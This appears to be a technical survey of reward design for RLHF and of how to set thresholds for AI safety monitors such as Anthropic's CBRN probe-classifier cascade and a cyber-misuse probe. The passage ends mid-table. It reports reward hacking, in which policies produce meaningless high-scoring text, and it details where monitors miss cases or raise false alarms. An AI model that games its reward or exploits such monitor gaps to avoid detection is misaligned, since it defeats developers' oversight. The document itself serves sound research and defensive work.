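*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* avoids unbounded rewards by having the model spread probability over ratings from 1 to 9. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_s P(A rated s) × P(B rated below s)

The preference probability can equal 1 without extreme ratings, for example if A always gets a 6 and B always gets a 5. Moving some of A's probability from rating k to k + 1 raises the preference probability in proportion to the chance that B is rated k. Training therefore drives the winner's ratings up and the loser's down until the two sets of ratings no longer overlap, after which the push towards 9 fades. Extra labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" can confine each response to part of the scale.

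Other reward models return a margin of error with each reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such designs, including ensembles of reward models and models with a Bayesian last layer. If two rewards differ by 5 and each has a margin of error of 1, the difference lies between 3 and 7, so the preference probability lies between 0.953 and 0.999.

These intervals mainly reflect how much data the model has seen, not how much people disagree. If every member of an ensemble trains on the same single vote for A, they may all become near-certain of A, and the interval would then be narrow even though 30% of annotators disagree.

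The Bayesian last layer has another weakness with near-certain pairs. In the exact formula, a pair with predicted probability p adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), so a pair at 0.9999 adds about 1/2,500 as much as a pair at 0.5. Like earlier work, "RewardUQ" drops this factor to save computation, so near-certain pairs reduce the reported uncertainty as much as balanced ones do.

### Effects on accuracy and calibration

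There is little evidence that these methods rank responses more accurately. Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model was 60.5% accurate on RM-Bench with one example in its prompt and 70.8% accurate with 64, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model was 70.2% accurate without any examples.

The evidence for ordinal scores is stronger. The 32-billion-parameter ordinal model averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. The two models were built on different language models, which may explain some of the difference. Adding the quality labels raised the average by only 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes.

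Hong and colleagues tested calibration by reversing some of the example preferences in the prompt and checking whether the model reversed its verdict on the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 26 percentage points for a Bradley–Terry model that also trained with examples in its prompt, 25 for the Bayesian model without the penalty and 10 with it. The penalty caused the improvement. But a sensible judge who saw 30% of the examples reversed might follow the majority every time, and would then do badly on this test.

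None of the four designs in "RewardUQ" was consistently best. The starting model and its size mattered more than the design. Designs that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model.

### Effects on the trained policy

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the loss functions. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs that a sentiment classifier had labelled and flipping 40% of the labels at random. The classifier then scored the trained model's reviews from 0 to 1.

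| Method | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

The two methods with a finite target did worst. The test suits rDPO very well, because the flips were random, as its formula assumes, and far more common than in most preference data. Training also made only 1.6 passes over the data, so the model had little chance to memorise individual votes.

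Smoothing did help when a separate reward model was trained on the flipped labels and then used for reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Smoothing can apparently hurt in DPO and still help in a reward model, though this is one small experiment.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on real preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, assuming an ε of 0.1. Compared with the starting model, the win rate against the preferred responses in the data rose by 46% with DPO, 39% with cDPO and 51% with rDPO. Kim and colleagues also report that their penalty made DPO more robust to noisy preferences, on standard benchmarks and a public health task.

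Hong and colleagues used their Bayesian reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The trained model solved 53.8% of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with 51.4% when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model and 50.4% when it came from a program that checked the final answer. The 2.4-point lead over Bradley–Terry is only 12 problems, about the size of the sampling error. The Bayesian reward model also had eight worked examples of correct and incorrect mathematics in its prompt. With λ = 0.5, the result was 50.2%.

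"RewardUQ" leaves out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates on their own, so its results can't show whether a policy would learn better from a reward model that outputs uncertainty estimates.

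## Should reinforcement learning be rewarded with a probability or a logit?

Suppose a classifier scores two of a policy's responses for quality and gives them logits of 8 and 10. The corresponding probabilities are 0.99966 and 0.99995, which differ by only 0.0003, so using the probability as the reward barely distinguishes the two responses. Using the logit preserves the difference, but it also keeps rewarding the policy for higher scores, even where nobody has checked that a higher score still means a better response.

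### One pair of responses under three rewards

The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, as in the derivation of DPO. If β = 0.1 and two responses start out equally likely, the second becomes e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as the first with the logit reward, but only 1.003 times as likely with the probability reward.

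The choice also affects how fast the policy learns. Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of several responses, from each reward. This difference is the advantage, and training raises or lowers a response's log-probability roughly in proportion to it. For this pair, the advantages are −1 and 1 with logits, but only about −0.00015 and 0.00015 with probabilities.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) gives general limits for this compression. If two logits lie between −R and R, the gap between their sigmoids is at most 1/4 and at least 1/(3 + e^R) of the gap between the logits. For R = 10, the lower limit is about 1/22,000.

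A third possible reward is the logarithm of the probability. The table shows how much each of the three rewards differs between two responses whose logits differ by 2.

| Logits of the two responses | Gap in probability | Gap in log-probability | Gap in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and −8 | 0.0003 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 8 and 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 2 |

The log-probability behaves like the logit for responses that score badly and like the probability for responses that score well.

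### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for a bounded reward. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response that the model wrote before reinforcement learning:

r_PAR = σ(r − r_ref)

The sigmoid of the new response's reward minus the reference's reward is the probability that the new response is preferred. Early in training, the policy's responses score about as well as the reference, so the difference is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. If the two responses in the example have rewards of 8 and 10 and the reference also has 8, they earn 0.50 and 0.88. In the experiments, a sigmoid without the reference did much worse, and one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

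Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second network called the critic to predict future rewards. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
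| Reward model's score, unchanged | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on the unchanged score led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy produces responses that score highly without being good. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, one such policy produced a meaningless string of technical words. Clipping may have failed because its limits rose with the running average. In a separate run, a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced the hacking.

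The comparison somewhat overstates PAR's advantage because the KL penalty was weak, at 0.005. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate of the unshaped reward. A bounded reward makes any KL penalty more effective. The starting model averages 0.5 under PAR, so the policy can gain at most 0.5. At 0.005 per nat, the penalty for drifting more than 100 nats exceeds the largest possible gain.

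PAR seems to help because very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable and because high scores from the reward model were unreliable. The preference probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, a reward difference of only 1.4, and less well above that. A logit reward would therefore have been largest in the range where the score was least reliable.

On a second set of preferences, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under PPO with the unchanged score, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint, so its main benefit is giving the developer more time to stop training before the policy gets worse.

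The benefit was smaller with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unchanged score and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, the unchanged score did slightly better, with a win rate of 84% against 81% for PAR.

### Two cases for the logit

In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that turn a still image into a video. Their reward model is a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish real videos from generated ones. A good discriminator often gives generated videos a near-zero probability of being real, so two of them might have logits of −10 and −8. When Ye and colleagues put the logits through a sigmoid, the advantages had almost no variance and training stalled. They used raw logits instead, and clipped both the logits and the advantages to fixed ranges. They report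 the stall without scores, so the size of the sigmoid's effect is unclear.

Clipping did not prevent reward hacking. When the only reward was for motion between neighbouring frames, the motion score on a standard benchmark rose from the starting model's 85.9 to 91.0, but the appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6 and a measure of distance from real videos rose from 396 to 503. Ye and colleagues then added a reward for long-term motion, matched the noise levels of two parts of the loss, and kept retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest videos. With these changes, the motion score was 87.0, the appearance score 83.6 and the distance 402.

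The better-measured case comes from Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. A flow language model starts from random noise and refines a whole answer over several steps, instead of writing one token at a time. Han and colleagues train a critic to look at a half-finished answer and predict the probability V that the finished one will pass an automatic check. The unfinished answer consists of continuous numbers, so they can follow the gradient from the critic straight back into the policy. The two possible objectives give gradients in the same direction but of different sizes:

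∇ logit(V) = ∇V / (V(1 − V))

Maximising V instead of its logit therefore shrinks an example's gradient about 10,000-fold when V is 0.0001 or 0.9999. Han and colleagues maximise the logit, which raised accuracy from 44.0% to 58.2% on a game where the model must reach 24 from four given numbers. When they maximised V instead, the best accuracy was 4.0 points lower and the final accuracy 6.1 points lower. Their optimiser, AdamW, largely compensates for gradients that are small on every example, so the loss in accuracy probably occurs because examples with an extreme V contribute almost nothing compared with others in the same batch.

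This also depended on an up-to-date critic. Once retraining stopped, the critic's predicted probability of success approached 1 while the policy's actual accuracy fell to 0.5%.

A higher average logit doesn't always mean more correct answers, even with a perfect critic. Suppose a policy solves one problem 99% of the time and another 90% of the time. Raising the first to 99.99% adds 4.6 to its logit, and lowering the second to 10% subtracts 4.4. The average logit rises, but the expected number of solved problems falls from 1.89 to 1.10. The average log-probability would fall by about 1.1. Maximising the logit can speed up learning, but the developer should still judge the policy by its success rate.

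### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reward variance, which is how much rewards vary across a policy's own responses to a prompt. Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, which depends only on how the model ranks responses. A model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still produce low reward variance, if it gives all the responses nearly equal rewards.

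Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If all likely responses earn nearly the same reward, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is small. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins, which rules out fast learning.

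The sigmoid can reduce variance in this way. When two responses are equally likely and have logits of 0 and 2, the sigmoid turns those logits into probabilities 0.38 apart, about 1,300 times the gap for logits of 8 and 10. The variance at 8 and 10 is therefore about 1.7 million times smaller, which raises the lower limit on training time about 120-fold.

A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a much higher reward than all the others. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for every response.

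For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained five other reward models to imitate its preferences, and built a sixth by moving ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order. They used each of the six to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The true quality of Pythia's outputs improved more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones.

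After one epoch, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to illustrate the point.

For the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect reward model's rewards worked better than training on ArmoRM's own. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall. In a test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

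Multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance a hundredfold without adding information, so Razin and colleagues first put all the reward models on the same scale. Multiplying a sigmoid reward by a constant makes the updates larger for every response, but the gap in reward between logits of 8 and 10 is still 1,300 times smaller than the gap between logits of 0 and 2.

### What dividing by the standard deviation restores

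GRPO changes the scale separately for every prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where ε is a small constant. For a group of two with logits of 8 and 10, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the rewards are logits or probabilities, provided ε is much smaller than 0.0002. Division therefore undoes the compression completely. It can't do so after rounding, since bf16 stores both probabilities as exactly 1, which leaves no difference to divide.

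It also can't undo compression that is uneven within the group, as with these four responses.

| Logit | Advantage, logits as rewards | Advantage, probabilities as rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.24 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 0.452 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.524 |

With probabilities as rewards, training mainly separates the first response from the other three. A developer may want this if scores above 4 aren't reliable.

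Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the effect of extreme logits. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that however large a penalty one response in a group of K receives, its advantage can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is about −2.5 for a group of eight. By symmetry, a large reward can't raise an advantage above (K − 1)/√K. But as one reward becomes more extreme, the advantages of all the other responses approach the same value.

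The main drawback of division is that it magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when a reward model's scores are noisy and close together, division turns even meaningless differences into advantages of ordinary size. Removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

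Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a policy overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied policies that learn to state probabilities for uncertain outcomes, and found that the division pushes them towards extreme predictions. Without it, the gradients were approximately unbiased.

This helps explain why the studies of rewards disagree. In both studies where the logit did better, nothing undid the sigmoid's compression. Ye and colleagues only subtracted the mean, and Han and colleagues used a critic-based method, which has no groups. Fu and colleagues normalised advantages over each batch in PPO and within each group in GRPO. They also applied the sigmoid to centred rewards, which gave them a second protection against stalling.

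### When the policy almost always succeeds

Even a perfect reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from if every response in a group earns the same amount. This often happens in mathematics and programming, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. For p = 0.99 and G = 8, the chance is 92%. The policy would have to write about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one group with a gradient.

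A group with a single failure also provides a weaker training signal than an evenly split one. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the largest possible GRPO gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. With seven successes and one failure, the largest possible gradient is about two thirds of what it is with four of each.

One remedy is to generate extra groups of responses and discard those in which all rewards agree. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), this stabilises training but takes a lot of compute, because the policy has to generate responses before they can be discarded. The paper's method instead predicts each problem's difficulty and keeps those with intermediate chances of success. Both approaches leave the nearly solved problems unused.

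Hiss and colleagues did use such problems, ranking the correct solutions by quality. The small model's own rankings had done harm on grade-school word problems, but rankings from a stronger model, combined with DPO, raised the small model's success rate there from 67.8% to 75.5%.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, made failures more common instead. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It failed between one and seven times on 2,147 of them. For each of these problems, they took one failed attempt, cut it off at nine points, and measured how often the model could still reach the right answer from each point. They then trained the model to continue from the point where its success rate was closest to 50%.

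Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. Keeping the first half of each failed attempt gave 44.3% and avoided most of the measuring, so the exact place to cut wasn't critical.

The trained model was better at recovering from a bad start but gained less from a good one, apparently because it had become more likely to abandon its early reasoning. The method also needs at least one failure per problem, so it couldn't use another 2,455 problems that the model had solved in all 128 attempts. When the gains levelled off, Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the improved model and got some further improvement.

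### A logarithm for near-certain failure

A policy can also become near-certain to choose a mediocre outcome. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted models to decline tasks they would probably get wrong. The obvious reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an intermediate value, c, for declining (the fallback). They tested this reward on a small network that had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square. At c = 0.4, GRPO and a similar method without the division both soon produced a policy that always retreated.

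They prove that the gradient of the expected reward vanishes whenever any one outcome becomes near-certain, including a bad one. Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) ln p_S + c ln(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the policy's chance of success and p_E its chance of an error. The logarithms act as barriers, because the objective falls towards minus infinity as success becomes impossible.

Suppose a policy declines with probability 0.9998, succeeds with probability 0.0001 and errs with probability 0.0001. If each outcome has its own logit and c is 0.4, the gradient on the success logit is 0.00006 for the expected reward and 0.6 for the logarithmic objective, which is 10,000 times as large.

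In practice, Arora and colleagues estimate the gradient from a group of attempts, and the estimate is zero if every attempt ends in the fallback. With 16 attempts per group, this policy would succeed at least once in only about one group in 625. The logarithm gives that rare success a large weight, but the policy learns nothing from the other groups. Arora and colleagues got better results with more attempts per group, especially at high values of c.

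For mathematics, one model was trained at five levels of caution, selected by a sentence in the prompt. Compared with ordinary training, the most cautious level reduced errors on AIME problems from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems.

The logarithm doesn't help with problems that the policy nearly always solves, because the gradient of the new objective also vanishes as p_S approaches 1. Those problems still need a method such as failure-prefix conditioning.

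### Choosing and limiting the reward

A sigmoid with a reference response suits a reward model that was trained on human preferences and stays fixed during reinforcement learning. The policy will eventually find responses that such a model overrates, and the sigmoid limits the reward for them. A developer can check where the scores stop being reliable by comparing preference probabilities with judgments by people or a separate judge, as Fu and colleagues did.

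Centring is less suitable for a monitor, because a monitor's logit of 0 has a fixed meaning. If a reference response has a harm logit of 10 and a new response has a harm logit of 8, the difference of 2 gives a centred reward of 0.88, although the new response is still almost certainly harmful. Centring could help early in training, when every response is harmful, but a high centred reward doesn't mean that the policy has become safe.

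The logit is a better choice if the developer keeps retraining the classifier on the policy's latest responses and the training method doesn't divide by a standard deviation. The logit needs a fixed limit, ideally the most extreme score that the evidence can support. If labelled cases can confirm error rates only down to 1 in 1,000, that limit is a logit of 6.9. Responses with logits of 8 and 10 then earn the same reward, which is reasonable if nobody knows whether the second is better.

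Dividing the logit by a temperature before applying the sigmoid is a compromise between rewarding the probability and rewarding the logit. At T = 4, logits of 8 and 10 become 0.88 and 0.92. That gap is about 150 times as large as at T = 1, and the reward still can't exceed 1. Fu and colleagues mostly tried steeper curves, and they regard the best rate of saturation as an open question.

The reward also affects how a developer decides when to stop training. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the PAR reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so the reward curve was a useful signal. An unclipped logit can keep rising while the responses get worse, so the developer needs regular checks by a judge whose scores aren't used in training.

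## Where should a monitor's threshold sit when scores crowd near 0 and 1?

A developer should set a monitor's threshold by scoring a large sample of harmless traffic and choosing the score that only a small share of the sample, such as 0.1%, exceeds. A round probability such as 0.5 or 0.99 is a poor choice because the error rate at a given score can vary widely between monitors and kinds of traffic. The sample has to resemble the traffic the monitor will handle in both length and content, since a small shift in the scores can double the number of false alarms.

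### Why 0.5 and 0.99 are arbitrary

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the probabilities are calibrated and a false alarm costs as much as a miss. If a false alarm costs C_F and a miss costs C_M, the cheapest rule is to flag a message when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

A threshold of 0.99 is therefore right only if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. Few developers have chosen 0.99 for that reason. Kramár and colleagues explicitly weight false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. They then choose the threshold that minimizes the weighted average of these error rates on validation data.

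The scale of the scores also differs between monitors, and any rescaling, such as temperature scaling, moves the right threshold.

Language models that state a probability in words have the same problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, for the percentage chance that a passage requested or supplied prohibited help with cyberattacks. To keep false alarms within their limit, they had to set the threshold at 63% for users' requests and 73% for the assistant's text, values that would have been hard to guess in advance.

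### A quantile of harmless scores

To aim for a false-alarm rate of α, the developer scores n harmless messages and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags a new message only if it scores strictly higher. With 10,000 harmless messages and a target of 0.1%, k is 9,991, so nine messages in the sample score above the threshold.

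The formula uses n + 1 because a new harmless message from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions around the sorted sample. Its chance of landing above position k is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is 10/10,001 here. This chance is an average over possible samples, so the false-alarm rate of any one threshold can be higher or lower.

For a target of 0.1%, the rule needs at least 999 harmless messages, because with fewer, k is larger than n. The detector in *IDEA* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in agents that operate computer screens, sets the threshold to infinity in that case and so never raises an alarm.

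Some developers use the highest harmless score as the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate is then 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless scores in the sample. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) shows that, for software that detects computer intrusions, using only part of one day's harmless data to set the threshold raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

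The sigmoid preserves order, so in exact arithmetic the developer gets the same ranking by sorting logits or probabilities. In practice, logits are safer because rounding can make different high probabilities equal. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's thresholds directly on its logits.

### Tied scores

Suppose 40 of the 10,000 harmless messages tie for the highest score. If the monitor flags only scores above the threshold, a threshold at that score flags none of them, and any lower threshold flags all 40. The measured false-alarm rate can be 0% or at least 0.4%, but not 0.1%. If the monitor also flags scores equal to the threshold, a threshold meant to give 0.1% gives 0.4%.

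Tied scores can come from rounding or from a preliminary filter, such as the one in *IDEA*, which assigns a score of minus infinity to every step that fails a first check. If 99.5% of harmless steps fail the check and the target false-alarm rate is 1%, the threshold is also minus infinity. Every step that passes the check then raises an alarm, and the actual false-alarm rate is 0.5%.

Whole-number scores also cause ties. Alfano and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 1% of 3,846 harmless conversations, or 38. Their probe flagged 38. Kimi K3, which gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, flagged only 23, because the next lower threshold can add enough tied conversations to exceed the limit. At these thresholds, the probe detected 65% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 detected 28%. Part of that gap may exist because Kimi K3's threshold allowed fewer false alarms.

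A developer can reach a rate between those of two thresholds by flagging tied messages at random. In the example with 40 tied messages, flagging each with a probability of one in four gives a rate of 0.1% on average. But the same message could then pass on one day and raise an alarm on the next. Breaking the ties with more information, such as the original logits, is better.

### When one case in 10,000 is harmful

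A quantile threshold controls how many harmless messages raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common harmful messages are.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and its probabilities are accurate on such a mixture. It gives a new message a 0.999 chance of being harmful. If only a share π of real traffic is harmful, compared with π_train in the training data, the corrected logit is

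z_real = z + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π_train / (1 − π_train))

For balanced training data, the last term is 0. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the middle term is −9.2. The score of 0.999 has a logit of 6.9, so the corrected logit is −2.3, which means a 9% chance that the message is harmful. On this traffic, a message needs a score of 0.9999 to have a 50% chance of being harmful, and 0.999999 to have a 99% chance.

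The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages look the same as they did in training and only their proportions differ. That is often untrue, because developers tend to train on unusually difficult harmless messages. The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit, so it doesn't change how messages rank or which ones a quantile threshold flags. It matters to people who read the score as a probability or set the threshold according to how bad misses and false alarms are.

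Now suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful messages and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, it catches 90 of them and also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 590 alarms are real. The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm rates, keeping detection at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
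|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the threshold lowers detection, but at low base rates the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 0.05%, raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to 26%.

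### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's system for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has two stages. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained reads the language model's activations at every token. If its score crosses a first threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both logits:

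z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so fewer than 1% of escalated queries were flagged.

The first threshold can be this low because an escalation uses only some computing time, while a final flag means refusing a user. The finished system added about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that ran one large classifier on every exchange, though newer models and other improvements account for some of the reduction.

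The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged, harmful ones included, so it is a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of those, about 410 of every 500 flags would be false.

Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, because otherwise a classifier could look better just by refusing more. Two earlier systems with thresholds set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A public data set can therefore give roughly the right threshold, but the developer still has to measure the refusal rate on production traffic.

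### Training for the highest score

A monitor that works during a reply has to score each token before the exchange is finished, but each training exchange has only one label. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the scores in the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token:

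w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

Here z̄_t is the average logit over the latest 16 tokens. In a harmful exchange, a position with an average logit of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss.

In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the loss on the worst mistake. If one position out of 100 has an average logit of 4 and the rest have −4, that position gets 97% of the weight. Training then lowers the score that would have caused the false alarm. In tests on recorded attempts to get harmful answers, the weighting and the 16-token average each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

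### Averaging logits or probabilities

Averaging logits over 16 tokens prevents most isolated spikes from raising an alarm. If 15 tokens have a logit of −6 and one has a logit of 20, the average is −4.4, a probability of 0.01. But a single logit of 150 would raise the average to 3.75, a probability of 0.98. Averaging probabilities instead limits each token's contribution to 1/16, but compresses the part of the scale where the threshold lies.

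The choice also matters when the system combines the probe with the classifier. The table uses Anthropic's weights for two messages on which the probe and classifier disagree.

| Probe | Classifier | Average of probabilities | Average of logits, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Averaging probabilities gives almost the same result for both messages. Averaging logits gives more influence to whichever model is more certain.

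This helps only if the extra certainty reflects greater accuracy. An overconfident classifier whose logits are twice as large as they should be has twice the influence it should have. A developer who applies temperature scaling to one of the two models therefore has to choose the weights again.

Cunningham and colleagues found that weighting a probe and a small classifier equally was close to the best choice, though they chose the weights on the test data, which probably inflates the result a little. This combination also worked better than two classifiers. The probe and classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, so the probe was less likely to make the same mistakes as a classifier.

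### Which scores need a second opinion?

Anthropic sends every high probe score to the second stage, while Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind send only scores in the middle range. When harm is rare, relying on very low scores without a second check is usually safe. Relying on very high scores is riskier, because a score of 0.999 from a probe trained on balanced data can mean only a 9% chance of harm.

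Kramár and colleagues choose the middle range by considering every pair of lower and upper thresholds on the probe's logits. They don't simply go the same distance above and below a single threshold, because mistakes at the two ends have different consequences. When the computing budget falls between what two pairs require, they pick one of the pairs at random for each message.

Some systems have more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes and continues with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

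### One alarm per conversation

If any token can raise an alarm, a long conversation gives the monitor many chances to raise a false one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for n independent chances, each with a false-alarm rate of p:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If checks are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. On the same assumption, a rate of 0.05% per token would give a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens a 39% chance of raising an alarm. But the scores of neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 50% given only the per-token rate.

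The threshold should be a quantile of the highest scores from each harmless conversation. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for groups of software agents that jointly scout a network, uses this method with 299 harmless streams of web requests. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 297th of the 299 maxima in ascending order. Each stream's thousands of requests count as one observation because they can cause only one alarm.

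Developers also have to decide what counts as one case. Gao had an AI agent attempt each task ten times and treated the ten attempts as one case, which might suit a system that retries. A probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test was small, but it shows that a probe can rank attempts well on average and still be useless at a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

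### Reflection AI's probe

Alfano and colleagues built their probe at Reflection AI to monitor Beam, the company's language model, for cyber misuse. The probe has about 350,000 weights and passes information from one token to the next. They divided conversations into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk.

They first set separate thresholds for requests and for the assistant's text, because scores for harmless text differ between the two. Then they moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of the harmless validation conversations triggered an alarm. With these thresholds, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3.

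At the level of whole conversations, however, the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred. The probe was also trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

The false-alarm rate depends just as much on whether it is measured per chunk or per conversation. The probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless test conversations, but 5.4% of those conversations.

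With the thresholds fixed, the share of harmless conversations that the probe flagged also varied widely by source.

| Source of harmless conversations | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
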